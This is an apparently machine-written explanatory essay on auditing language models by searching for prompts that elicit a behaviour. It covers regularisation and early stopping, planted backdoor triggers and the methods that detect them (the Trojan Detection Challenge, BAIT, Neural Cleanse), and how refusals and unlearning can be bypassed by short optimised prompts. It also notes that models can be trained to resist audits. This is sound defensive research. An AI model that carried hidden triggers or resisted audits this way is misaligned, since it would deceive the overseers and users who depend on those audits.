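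The sampling settings narrow the range further. Li and colleagues drew each token only from the most probable ones that together made up 90% of the probability, because this kept unwanted characters out of the proposals. As a result, the investigator can't propose an input containing any token outside that group, however well the input would work. This would almost certainly exclude a planted trigger made of random characters. GCG's search doesn't favor ordinary text, so it could at least reach such a trigger.

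The training prompts determine which strategies the investigator starts with. Li and colleagues tested this with harmful target outputs. Replacing real chatbot conversations with synthetic ones in the training data didn't change the success rate on the audited model, but the investigator's prompts worked less often on other models. The real conversations may have contained tricks that people had already found to work on many models.

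Transfer between models lets an auditor reuse a proposer instead of training a new one each time. Morris and colleagues found that an inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 worked reasonably well on the larger versions. But an auditor learns little about what is unusual in the model under audit from a proposal that works on many models. For learning what a company's customers will encounter, the best training prompts come from that company's own traffic, because the supervised stage then approximates the posterior under real use.

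## When should the search stop?

An auditor can also regularise a search by stopping it early, without changing its objective. This works only if the search fits the plausible parts of an answer before the implausible ones. Mathematicians have worked out when that happens for linear inverse problems, and it happens reliably in some image problems. Whether it happens for prompts is an open question.

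### How the number of steps replaces a penalty

The standard example is Landweber iteration, which Louis Landweber proposed for ill-posed problems in 1951. It is gradient descent on the misfit between Ax and the data y, and it repeats the step

x_k = x_{k−1} + τAᵀ(y − Ax_{k−1})

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A and τ is now the step size. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) derives what k steps do to each part of the answer. Along a direction with singular value s, the step is

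x_k = x_{k−1} + τs(y − s x_{k−1})

Direct inversion would return y/s. Subtracting both sides from y/s gives

y/s − x_k = (1 − τs²)(y/s − x_{k−1})

so every step multiplies the remaining distance to y/s by 1 − τs². If the search starts at zero, then after k steps

x_k = [1 − (1 − τs²)^k] × y/s

The bracket is a filter factor, like Tikhonov's s²/(s² + α). It approaches 1 quickly where s is large and slowly where s is small. For small s, it is roughly kτs² and Tikhonov's factor is roughly s²/α, so k steps act much like a penalty with α = 1/(kτ).

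In the earlier two-number example, the singular values are 1 and 0.01, the true input is (1, 1) and the measured output is (1, 0.02). With τ = 1, the first input value is correct after one step. Direct inversion gives 2 for the second input value. After 100 steps, its filter factor is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 0.00995, which reduces the 2 to 0.0199. Tikhonov's method with α = 1/100 gives 0.0198.

The starting point matters as much as the number of steps. *Tikhonov and Landweber convergence rates* (2015) shows that, for any start and with exact data, the error in each direction after k steps is the starting error multiplied by (1 − τs²)^k. In directions where s is small, the answer stays near the start for a long time. If the search in the example starts at (5, 5), it returns (1, 4.97) after 100 steps. A penalty on the distance from (5, 5) gives almost the same answer. Stopping early therefore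 favors inputs near the chosen start.

### The error falls, then rises

If the search in the example starts at zero and keeps going, the second value creeps up from 0 towards 2, passing the true value of 1 on the way:

| Steps | Second value | Error in that value | Misfit to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0198 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.0181 |
| 6,931 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.0100 |
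| 20,000 | 1.73 | 0.73 | 0.0027 |
| 50,000 | 1.99 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

Mathematicians call this pattern semi-convergence. The misfit falls at every step, so it gives no sign of when the error starts to rise.

Morozov's discrepancy principle stops the search at the first step where the misfit is at most c times the noise level, with c slightly above 1. The true input's misfit to the noisy data equals the measurement error, 0.01 in the example, so a search that gets below that level must be fitting noise. With c = 1.1, the search stops after 5,979 steps and returns 0.90 for the second value. With c = 2, it would stop after one step and return 0.0002. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* recommends keeping c below 2, because the error in the recovered input is certain to be still falling while the misfit is more than twice the noise level.

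The good result with c = 1.1 is partly luck. If the measurement error had been −0.01 instead of 0.01, the measured output would have been (1, 0). The misfit would have dropped to zero after one step, and the rule would have returned 0 for the second value. The principle keeps a search from fitting noise, but it can't recover information that the noise hides.

*Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (Benning and Burger, 2018) traces the study of early stopping as a regularization method to the 1970s and 1980s. *Uncertainty Quantification for Landweber Iteration with Randomized Normal-Operator Approximation* (2026) notes that later work applied Landweber iteration to nonlinear problems, again with a stopping rule based on the discrepancy principle. Language models are also nonlinear, but these methods assume an input that can change by small amounts.

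### Networks that fit pictures before noise

A neural network can show the same pattern even without a formula for its filter factors. The deep image prior, which Ulyanov and colleagues introduced in 2018, cleans up a noisy photograph using a network trained on no other images. The network starts with random parameters and turns a fixed random input into a picture. Gradient descent then adjusts the parameters until the picture matches the noisy photograph.

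The network is large enough that, given enough steps, it will reproduce the photograph exactly, including the noise. But its design makes smooth shapes and repeated textures easier to fit than random specks, so the picture improves at first and then gets worse as the network fits the noise. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior* that most earlier work reported peak quality, which researchers could find only by comparing each picture with the clean original. The best step to stop at varies considerably from image to image, and Wang and colleagues found no connection between the trends in fitting loss and picture quality.

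Researchers have tried several ways to detect the peak without the original. *Towards the Automation of Deep Image Prior* (2019) adds artificial noise to the photograph and measures how much of that noise appears in the picture at each step. Wang and colleagues track how much the picture varies over a window of recent steps, 100 by default. This variation tends to be lowest near the peak, so their program stops once the variation has passed its minimum. On 1,024 photographs with real noise, the result was on average within 0.95 decibels of the peak, or a squared error about a quarter higher than at the best step.

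Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, treat stopping as a validation problem. Suppose someone has two photographs of the same scene with independent noise. The network fits one, and a program compares its picture with the other. The expected squared difference is

(squared error against the clean image) + (noise variance)

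The noise variance is the same at every step, so the difference is smallest where the true error is smallest. We can find that step without knowing how noisy the photographs are. Usually there is only one photograph, so Huang and colleagues build a substitute for the second. For example, they compare one colour channel of the picture with another channel of the photograph, or they hide about 2% of the photograph's pixels from the network and check its picture against those.

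On one set of highly structured images with Gaussian noise, the colour-channel rule stopped an average of 0.18 decibels short of the peak. The variance rule often stopped too soon and averaged 2.75 decibels short, which nearly doubles the squared error. The comparison may be unfair to the variance rule, because Huang and colleagues used a window of 1,000 steps and a modified network. Still, the validation idea is more useful to an auditor because it doesn't depend on a noise level.

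### A chosen target has no noise

An invented target has no noise, so under Morozov's principle the search would continue until the model is certain to produce the target. The auditor has to choose a stopping threshold some other way.

One option is to stop once an input works as well as a natural prompt. Li and colleagues used this threshold when they tested their investigator on continuations of web passages, looking for a text that made the continuation at least as probable as the original passage did. The reasoning resembles Morozov's. If the true input makes the output only this probable, then raising the probability further isn't evidence of getting closer to that input.

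If nobody has seen the model produce the target output, there is no original prompt to provide a stopping threshold. The auditor could instead write 100 ordinary prompts on the subject, find that the best one gives the target a 2% chance, and stop the search at the first input that reaches 2%. This limits how strongly the input forces the target, but not what the input looks like, because jumbled text can also reach 2%. If none of the 100 prompts gives the target more than a one in a million chance, the auditor has already learned more about the model's disposition from them than a successful search would show.

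*Foundation Priors* (2025) describes three rules for when to stop revising a prompt, whether by hand or by program: when the outputs are close enough to what the user wants, when further revisions change little, or after a fixed number of rounds. It treats the choice of rule as reflecting the user's preferences and constraints. An auditor should therefore fix the rule before the search and report it, as with the weight of a fluency penalty.

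Validation can help when the target is a set of outputs instead of one string. In Hu and colleagues' experiment with number sequences, even the true instruction left some loss on sequences held back from the search, because sampling is random. A search that pushed the loss on its own sequences far below that level would probably be overfitting to them. An auditor with a made-up target could do something similar by writing the same insult in ten ways, searching with five of them and tracking the probability of the other five. A request to repeat one particular wording would do little to raise the probability of the held-back wordings. However, the check would miss an unreadable string that leads to insults in general, because it detects overfitting to the wording, not unnatural inputs.

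### The start has to be natural and the steps small

Landweber iteration stays near its starting point because each step is small in the directions that the data barely determine. In a token search, however, a single swap replaces a tenth of a ten-token question, and ten swaps can replace all of it. Bhargava and colleagues ran GCG for 34 rounds on prefixes of at most ten tokens, which is enough to change every token three times.

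Stopping after k swaps guarantees that at most k tokens differ from the starting input, but not that the new tokens fit the sentence. Most strings that differ from a question in just two tokens are no longer questions. For example, replacing "capital" with a code fragment in "What is the capital of France?" ruins the sentence in one swap.

If the search starts from random tokens, stopping early returns a string that is still close to random and also works badly. Early stopping can work for the deep image prior, which also starts from random numbers, because the design of its network favors natural pictures. When the search can adjust tokens freely, nothing comparable favors sentences.

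Starting from natural text isn't enough to keep it natural if the search runs to the end. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave GCG fluent drafts but no prior, the final questions were still far from natural. A shorter run might have kept more of each draft but left the answer less probable.

A search can come closer to the deep image prior by adjusting the parameters of a language model that writes the prompt, as training an investigator does, instead of adjusting the prompt itself. The search then starts from a model that already writes fluent text, and each update slightly changes how it writes. Li and colleagues report that starting from a pretrained language model acts as an implicit regularizer towards fluency. Early stopping is more likely to work for this kind of search than for other text searches, if it works for text at all.

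### What happens when investigators train for too long

Li and colleagues used repeated passes of preference training (DPO) to train investigator models to elicit a fixed set of hostile sentences. They needed several passes because the hostile sentences were very different from the chatbot replies in the supervised training data. The score on test sentences rose at first, but after too many passes it could fall sharply, and the investigator began to output gibberish tokens.

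This looks like semi-convergence but probably has a different cause. In Landweber iteration the misfit keeps falling while the answer gets worse, but here the elicitation score itself got worse, so anyone monitoring it would notice. Li and colleagues suspect that the investigator's proposals had become too similar, so that later passes trained it on a very narrow set of examples.

The best stopping point also varied. In four experiments with up to 15 passes each, the investigators whose results were reported had trained for 4, 7, 7 and 10 passes. As with the deep image prior, a fixed number of steps would have suited only some runs.

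In Li and colleagues' experiments on harmful outputs, the inputs became less varied before the score fell. Each round consisted of 15 passes, and they kept the investigator from the pass with the highest score. That investigator sometimes had such low entropy that it was useless for telling the next round what to avoid, so for that purpose they used the investigator from the second pass, which tended to have a similar strategy but proposed more varied inputs. An auditor who wants to know the range of situations that lead to an output has reason to look at this earlier stopping point.

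But more training doesn't always make the inputs less natural. In a separate test, Li and colleagues ran nine of the outer rounds that penalise earlier strategies. Fluency dropped in the second round, when the penalty first applied, then rose steadily until it levelled off. Stopping at the second round would have given the least fluent inputs of the run.

### Stopping rules in other prompt searches

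*Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (Peng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes a search meant to stop an image generator from producing offensive pictures. The search adjusts the embedding of the user's prompt and the random noise from which the generator builds the picture, and it ends when a toxicity score falls below a preset level. Peng and colleagues use this threshold to save time and to keep the picture from straying too far from what the user asked for.

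The method meets both conditions for a useful early stop, since it starts from the user's own prompt and moves in small steps. But the adjusted embedding may not correspond to any text. The search also aims to remove a bad output, whereas an audit aims to find one.

Studies in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a model's answers suggest that too much optimisation can make the prompt worse. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), answers improved over four rewrites and became slightly worse after the fifth. In *Auto-Prompt Generation is Not Robust* (2024), performance was best around the fourth or fifth of six rounds. *Task Facet Learning* (2024) stops early so that the prompt doesn't overfit the training examples or pick up unnecessary information. However, the declines after the peak are small, and these studies measure the quality of the answers, which doesn't show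 whether a user would write the prompt.

Stopping early can shorten a search without improving its result. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025) ends the search when the validation score hasn't improved for several steps. With this rule, the searches ended within 17 steps instead of 30, and the final prompts scored slightly worse than those from the full run. They should have scored better if early stopping had worked as a regularizer.

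In SODA, Skapars and colleagues end the search early only when a string reproduces the output. A full search of 100,000 steps takes about 25 minutes on a model with 3 billion parameters, so stopping early saves a lot of computing time without limiting how well the input fits.

Stopping at the first success can still have an unintended regularising effect. A search that starts from an ordinary question and stops as soon as the model gives the target output will often return something closer to that question than a search that goes on to maximise the target's probability. SODA does not get this benefit because its starting point does not resemble text.

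### A test that would settle the matter

No published experiment seems to have followed a text search step by step and measured whether its earlier inputs reveal more about the model's disposition than its later ones. In the closest result, from *Was it Slander?*, searches that started from a trained inverter's guesses improved the fit but reduced the word overlap with the original inputs, as in the later phase of semi-convergence. But that comparison covers only the start and end of the search, so it doesn't show whether the overlap rose before it fell.

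A direct test could use 200 harmless target sentences, half of which the model gives fairly often in response to a large sample of ordinary prompts and half almost never. The two halves should match in length and in how probable the sentences are as plain text. For each target, GCG would run twice without a fluency penalty, once from an ordinary question on the subject and once from random tokens. Each run would last 200 steps and save the input at 20 points, including the start.

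To score a saved input, someone who hasn't seen the target would write 50 ordinary prompts about whatever the input seems to concern. The researchers would then compute the average probability of the target after those prompts. Saved inputs are informative if this average is high for targets that the model tends to produce and low for other targets. The scoring would take 400,000 runs of the model. The searches would take about 61 million at 768 candidates per step, so scoring would add less than 1% to the number of runs.

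If early stopping works as a regularizer, the gap between the two groups of targets should widen during the first steps of a search that starts from an ordinary question, then shrink. The researchers would have to choose the stopping threshold on half of the targets and test it on the rest, because choosing it after seeing all the results would make early stopping look better than it is. They should also compare the result with a fluency-penalised search that makes the target equally probable. If the gap is widest before GCG has changed any tokens, the ordinary question separates the two groups best on its own, and the search should be skipped.

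## How can a real finding be told from an artefact?

Researchers can plant a fault in a model, usually a trigger, and then check whether a search finds it. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) recommends this as a basic sanity check for tools that explain image networks, because the people running the test know the right answer. It adds that natural faults won't always resemble planted ones, so a method that passes may still miss them.

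### An unusually small pattern

In image classifiers, the size of the pattern was a good clue to whether a finding was real. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) tampered with four classifiers by stamping a small white square on 10% to 20% of the training images and giving all those images the same label. The classifiers stayed within three percentage points of their normal accuracy, but they gave that label to at least 97% of test images with the square.

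To detect the tampering, the researchers searched for a trigger for every class in turn. The search adjusts a colour pattern and a mask, which has a value for each pixel between 0 (keep the original) and 1 (replace it). It minimises

(classification loss for the class, over clean images) + λ × (sum of the mask's values)

and adjusts λ as it runs, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. Finding such a pattern proves nothing, because a large enough patch can simply cover the picture. A planted trigger gives one class a shortcut, however, so a much smaller pattern should be enough for that class than for the others.

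The anomaly index measures how unusual a class is. It divides the distance between the class's pattern size and the median size by a typical distance from the median. Suppose the median pattern covers 64 pixels, the typical distance is 13 and one class's pattern covers only 16. That class's index is (64 − 16)/13, or about 3.7. Wang and colleagues flagged small patterns with an index above 2. The four tampered classifiers, and two more that other researchers had tampered with, scored above 3, while the untampered versions scored below 2.

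The test also flagged some innocent classes, including 23 of the 1,283 in a face-recognition model. Wang and colleagues reply that these classes really were easier to force, which a user would want to know. So a small pattern that forces a class isn't proof of tampering, and *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* notes that such patterns can arise naturally.

The recovered patterns worked about as well as the planted ones but didn't always match them. For traffic signs, the recovered pattern was in the correct corner and covered 14.7 pixels instead of 16. In the two models from other researchers, it was in the wrong place and was much smaller than the planted trigger, about a sixth of its size in one model and an eleventh in the other. The penalty on size removes every pixel the classifier doesn't need, so the method can identify the class someone tampered with but return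 a different trigger from the one they planted.

Later methods have tried other regularizers. *DISTIL* (2025) uses an image generator to restrict the search, and reports up to 7.1% higher accuracy than competing methods on one benchmark. But comparing classes may be more useful for text. Most classes in a tampered classifier are not targets of the tampering, so they show how large a pattern the search normally needs.

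### The triggers that nobody found

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge set a similar problem for language models. The organisers planted ten triggers for each of 100 harmful target outputs in two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to produce a target after any one of its triggers. Competitors received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

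The scoring separated two achievements that are easy to confuse. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it read a submitted string. The other took each planted trigger, found the submitted string that shared the most word sequences with it, and averaged these overlaps. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, report these results for the smaller model, on a scale from 0 to 100:

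| Method | Match with the target output | Match with the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with published code | 6.8 | 10.9 |
| ARCA | 35.8 | 7.7 |
| Winning team's version of GCG | 98.7 | 16.7 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | not reported | 14 to 17 |

The winning team found strings that forced nearly every target output, but those strings were no more similar to the planted triggers than random sentences were. Its much better optimiser had mostly found more strings that nobody had planted.

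In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) describe how they won this track. They changed GCG's objective to focus on the target token the model was least likely to produce, because one wrong token can make the rest go wrong. With better settings, they also cut the average time per target from 120 seconds to 17. They then started GCG at triggers they already knew. It stayed at only about 33% of them in the final model and 5.5% in an earlier practice model, and moved from the others to strings that made the target more probable. So maximising p_m(y|x) leads the search away from most of the right answers, even when it starts at them.

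They also found that a search for one target often finished much faster if it started from the planted trigger of an unrelated target, sometimes within one to three steps. Nobody has explained this. The fine-tuning may have left a structure that connects the triggers, but an auditor who knows no triggers can't use it.

A real auditor would usually know less than the competitors, who had the exact targets, 200 of the triggers and the original models. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, concludes that developers should prioritise controlling their training data over auditing for triggers afterwards. He suspects, but hasn't tested, that the gap between the two scores grows with model size. The challenge may be a pessimistic case, because its organisers trained the models to resist this kind of search. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) describes a later competition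 that applies the same two measures to models that write code.

### Searching with more than a target string

Skapars and colleagues used SODA to recover six planted triggers from one of the challenge's models, and each result matched the planted string exactly. Four of the triggers were five unrelated words, and two were jumbles of letters and digits.

This doesn't overturn the challenge's result, because SODA used the logits that the model produced after each trigger, and full logits nearly determine a short input. Getting those logits requires running the model on the trigger, so the method wouldn't help an auditor who has only guessed what a hidden behaviour might look like. The six are also only examples, so they don't establish a success rate.

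*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the planted output instead of the trigger, and the auditor doesn't need to know that output in advance. Fine-tuning a model on many copies of a sentence teaches it to follow each word of that sentence with the next, even when the trigger is absent. The program adds the same token to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and compares the model's continuations. For most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. If the token is the first of a planted sentence, the model tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt.

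Trying every token as a possible beginning takes 32,000 trials on Llama-2, whereas a seven-token target has 32,000^7 possible wordings. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the decision rule, which flags a model when its score exceeds 0.9. Shen and colleagues tested 153 models and found that a poisoned model scored higher than a clean one 98% of the time with BAIT and 61% of the time, on average, with the methods they compared it with. Guessing would give 50%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned models produce planted sentences with unusually high and steady confidence.

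Passing this test is better evidence than a forced output, because clean models rarely pass it. However, BAIT finds the planted sentence but not its trigger, and it depends on the sentence staying much the same from prompt to prompt. A clean model might also complete a famous quotation after any prompt, so someone still has to read the sentence BAIT returns.

### When the trigger is meant to be rare

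An attacker has good reason to choose a rare trigger, since a common phrase would set off the behaviour in front of ordinary users. This makes a fluency prior risky. Suppose a trigger made of random characters always produces the target, giving it a target loss of 0, but has a fluency penalty of 100. A natural question with a fluency penalty of 40 produces the target once in a million times, giving it a target loss of 13.8. If the two terms are weighted equally, the question's total is 53.8 and the trigger's is 100. The search would return the question, although the trigger is a million times as effective.

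The attacker didn't choose the trigger by sampling from ordinary text, so a prior based on it is wrong here. Skapars and colleagues expect trained inverters to do badly at this task for the same reason. But a prior that favours gibberish would also be wrong, because some of the challenge's triggers were readable sentences.

A penalty on length makes no assumption about which tokens the trigger contains. It also leaves fewer strings that could work by accident. Suppose that one string in 10^20 happens to force a certain target in GPT-2 (the figure is invented):

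| Length of input | Possible inputs | Expected number that work by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1.3 × 10^14 | about one in a million |
| 5 tokens | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3,200 |
| 10 tokens | 10^47 | 10^27 |

If a three-token input works, it almost certainly isn't an accident. But 10^27 other strings as long as a ten-token trigger would work by accident, so the trigger couldn't be identified by its length. The gap between short and long triggers would be even larger if longer strings work by accident more often, as they probably do. The length penalty is therefore most useful when the attacker chose a short trigger. Even then, as with the image patterns, the search may return only part of the trigger, or a shorter string that has the same effect.

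An auditor can also require the string to work when added to many prompts, as a trigger usually must. Shen and colleagues point out that this makes the search harder, but it rules out strings that work with only one prompt.

The best prior may come from the audited model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that poisoned models can often be made to leak whole examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The method then searches the leaked text, rather than the whole vocabulary, for candidate triggers, and uses internal signals that appear when a trigger is present. This prior gives rare strings a high probability if the model has memorised them, but it can't help if the model leaks nothing.

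### What a success has to beat

Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how much a result should count. Let a result be anything the auditor observes, such as a search that forces the target. Then

odds of the disposition after the result = odds before it × P(result | disposition) / P(result | no disposition)

The likelihood ratio for a success is the search's success rate on models with the disposition divided by its success rate on models without it. If a search succeeds 99% of the time on models with the disposition and 95% of the time on models without it, the ratio is 1.04, so a success is almost no evidence that the model has the disposition. A failure would be more informative, with a ratio of 0.01/0.05, or one fifth.

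The audited result alone doesn't show how easily the search can force unrelated outputs, so the auditor has to measure that with controls. The simplest control runs the same search on unrelated targets, with the same number of steps and the same input length. These targets should have as many tokens as the suspected one and be about as probable as it is in ordinary text, since both affect how easily a search can force them. If the search forces most of them too, its success mainly reflects the optimiser's strength.

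Testing unrelated targets can't show whether the suspected sentence is unusually easy to force for some innocent reason. To check that, the auditor needs a comparison model that lacks the behaviour. The version from before fine-tuning is a natural choice, but if the behaviour came from the original training, both models will have it and the comparison will miss it. A better match would be a model given the same fine-tuning without the suspicious examples, but making one is expensive and requires access to the fine-tuning data.

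Some words also lead to an output for ordinary reasons. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a model that judges whether a review is positive. Adding "magnificent" pushes it towards "positive", but the word is not a planted trigger. The method therefore excludes words with a strong natural link to the target output. An audit of dispositions needs to use this exclusion carefully, because a natural link may be what the auditor wants to find.

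The outcome of a single search depends heavily on luck, so the search must be repeated from several random starts to measure how often it succeeds. These runs all use the same target and model, however, so 20 successes from 20 starts aren't 20 independent findings.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that a supplier trained a chat model to recommend a certain kettle. The target is one sentence of praise for it. The comparison model has the same fine-tuning without the material about kettles. The auditor runs 20 searches per target on each model and repeats this for 50 unrelated sentences. All the numbers are invented:

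| Target | Successes on audited model | Successes on comparison model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle sentence | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 12 |
| Average unrelated sentence | 6.2 of 20 | 6.0 of 20 | 0.2 |

The searches should not be treated as separate pieces of evidence. If they were, each success would multiply the odds by 3, because the success rate is 90% on one model and 30% on the other, and each failure would divide them by 7. The 18 successes and two failures would together multiply the odds by about 8 million.

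That number is meaningless, because the two models may differ on a particular sentence for reasons unrelated to tampering, and such a difference affects all 20 searches at once. The 50 unrelated sentences show how large these gaps can be. Suppose two of them (4%) had a gap of 12 or more. The auditor also needs to know how often real tampering produces such a gap, so she plants similar recommendations in ten test models and finds a gap that large in eight. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.04, or 20.

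If she initially put the chance of tampering at 5%, the odds were 1 to 19. They are now 20 to 19, a chance of about 51%. This is a good reason to investigate further but not to accuse the supplier. The estimate is also rough, because with only 50 control sentences, the true rate of large gaps could plausibly be between 0.5% and 14%, which puts the chance of tampering between about 23% and 90%. More control sentences would narrow this range, but more searches on the kettle sentence would hardly change it.

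The calculation assumes that she suspected the kettle before she ran the search. If she had scanned 1,000 sentences in an untampered model, about 40 would have shown a gap this large, so she would be wrong to pick the most striking one and apply the same ratio with the same 5%.

A supplier who expected the audit could also train the model to resist it. Straznickas and colleagues found the challenge's targets harder to force in the final model than in the practice model, which they think is probably because of the organisers' additional training. A planted target could therefore have a lower success rate than unrelated targets. An auditor should treat a large gap in either direction as unusual. Test models with planted behaviour should include some that resist the search.

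### A prompt shorter than its output

Length can also serve as a criterion when the target is a text that the model may have memorised. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio as

(number of tokens in the target) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it)

under greedy decoding. They count a text from the training data as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A 20-token quotation that follows a four-token prompt has a ratio of 5. A request to repeat the quotation has to contain it, so that prompt is longer than the output and the ratio is below 1. The rule thus excludes the trick that Li and colleagues' investigators kept learning.

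Nobody can check every prompt, so the researchers use GCG to search for short ones. The search starts with five random tokens and runs for up to 200 steps. If it succeeds, they repeat it with one token fewer, and if it fails, they repeat it with five more tokens and 20% more steps. A stronger optimiser might find a shorter prompt, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high.

One study of Pythia models used well-chosen control targets, which were 100 strings of random tokens and a set of sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. The search found no prompt shorter than its target for any of these. On the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it found one for almost half of a set of famous quotations. The rate for sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data fell in between, and those with shorter prompts were mostly stock phrases that appear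 many times online.

The news sentences are a more informative control than the random strings, because almost no random string could have passed. Under greedy decoding each prompt leads to one output, and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 50,000 times as many ten-token strings as shorter prompts. So at most about one random ten-token string in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt that produces it, whatever the model has memorised. News sentences are much more predictable, so a model might have compressed them without having seen them. These models didn't compress them, which supports reading a high compression ratio as a sign of memorisation.

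Schwarzschild and colleagues also replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients. It found slightly longer prompts, but the four kinds of text ranked in the same order, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of GCG.

The ratio can reveal text that a model no longer produces when asked. The researchers fine-tuned a small model on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer give any of those answers exactly, but short prompts still produced a considerable share of them. In another test, they instructed a chat model not to give famous quotations. The model refused an ordinary request, but a prompt of a few optimised tokens still produced the quotation. That prompt was only slightly longer than the one needed before the instruction.

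That last result also shows that the ratio doesn't measure a disposition, because the instruction changed what the model did with an ordinary request but hardly changed the ratio. A high ratio is evidence that the model has stored the text, not that users will see it. The ratio can also be high without memorisation, since a prompt that asks a model to count to 1,000 is much shorter than the answer. It doesn't apply to behaviours described in words, which have no fixed length. Single-token targets can't pass, because no prompt is shorter than one token, so Bhargava and colleagues' short prefixes aren't evidence of memorisation.

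### Deleting, rewording and changing the model

An auditor can test an input found by a search by deleting one token at a time, as Melamed and colleagues did with evil twins, to see which ones affect the output. If removing a token barely changes the output, leaving it out may make the input easier to interpret.

Deleting tokens from an input can't show whether it is an artefact. Natural prompts also contain padding and depend heavily on one or two tokens. Melamed and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimised prompts were especially sensitive to deletion and reordering, but a planted trigger can be just as sensitive. In one kind of attack in the TrojAI report, the trigger has two parts, and the model is trained to ignore either part alone. Deleting either part would stop the behaviour completely, as deleting part of an accidental string might.

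Paraphrasing the input is a better test of a broad disposition. If the search returns a readable question, the auditor can write ten versions in different words and run the model on each. A model that associates the subject with the output should produce it for many of them. The input "Florida governor" would probably pass this test with GPT-2. If no paraphrase produces the output, the original could still be either an accident or a trigger, because a trigger may depend on exact wording. Gibberish can't be paraphrased, but the auditor can write a question around its keywords and reword that.

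The paraphrases also need to be run on the comparison model, as a control. If the question already contains the target's content, as in a request to rewrite an offensive passage, all ten versions may produce the target on any competent model.

Results from trying the input on other models are harder to interpret. A planted trigger should work on the poisoned model and fail on clean ones, so success on other models suggests a shared tendency rather than tampering.

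If a string works on the audited model but fails on a clean one, that is only limited evidence of tampering. The search selected the string because it worked on the audited model, and even an accidental string may lose its effect on a model with slightly different parameters. Few of the inputs that Jones and colleagues found on GPT-2 and tried on GPT-3 gave the same toxic output. The auditor can correct for this by also searching on the clean model and trying those strings on the audited one. If strings fail equally often in both directions, the failures show only that strings found on one model tend not to work on the other.

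## Does a recovered input show what the model would do in use?

Suppose an input passes every check. It works on the audited model, fails on the comparison model and still works after rewording. The auditor now knows the finding is real, but not how often it will matter, because that also depends on how often people send the model similar inputs.

### Multiplying by the traffic

The rate of a behaviour in use is

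rate = Σ_x p_use(x) e(x)

where p_use(x) is the share of all requests that consist of the input x, and e(x) is its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply to x shows the behaviour. This is the average that describes a disposition, with real use supplying the situations. A search for inputs that force an output looks for a high e(x) and leaves p_use(x) unknown.

Suppose an audit finds two kinds of input that make a model insult its users. The first is a garbled string that draws an insult 99% of the time, but that people would type by chance only once in 10^45 requests. The expected number of insults from it is about 10^−36 per billion requests. The second is a family of ordinary requests for comments on a poem. These make up one request in 10,000 and draw an insult one time in 1,000, so they add 10^−7 to the overall insult rate, or 100 insults per billion requests. Ranking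 the two by elicitation probability would still put the string first, by a factor of 990.

There may be many such strings, but that hardly changes the result. If 10^27 others were equally improbable and worked equally well, together they would add one insult per 10^18 requests.

The string does matter if somebody publishes it. If one request in ten million then contains it, it will cause 99 insults per billion requests, about as many as the poems do. When people want the model to misbehave, p_use(x) depends on which strings they can find and share. An auditor who worries about deliberate misuse therefore can't dismiss a string just because nobody would think of it on their own.

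Transluce, the non-profit lab behind several of the trained investigators, treats finding an input and estimating how often it occurs as separate tasks. *Oversight Assistants* classes behaviour elicitation as a way to find out what could happen. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Sarah Schwettmann says the lab's investigators learn which situations might elicit a behaviour, but their results don't show how likely those situations are in the real world.

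### Why a language model's prior is not the traffic

A fluency penalty favours text that people might write, but it can be a poor estimate of p_use(x) because language models learn mostly from documents. A model may give a high probability to the opening of a news report, which few people send to a chatbot, and a low one to a hurried question with two typos and a pasted error message. Chat training doesn't necessarily fix this, because developers often train the model to predict only its own replies, not the users' messages.

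Small errors in token probabilities also multiply over the length of a request. If a language model gives each token of a 20-token request half its true probability, it underestimates the probability of the whole request by a factor of about a million. The error will be larger for some kinds of request than for others, so it can change which finding looks most important. Requests also come with a system prompt, earlier messages and attached files, all of which affect the reply.

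The developer can avoid most of this by using logs of real requests. Outside auditors usually don't have these logs. Schwettmann mentions realistic user simulators as an alternative, and public collections of chatbot conversations are another, although people who agree to share their chats may not be typical users.

Even with perfect logs, plain sampling is slow. If the behaviour occurs in one of every 10 million requests, an auditor would have to run about 30 million requests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Researchers have tried several faster methods.

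### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

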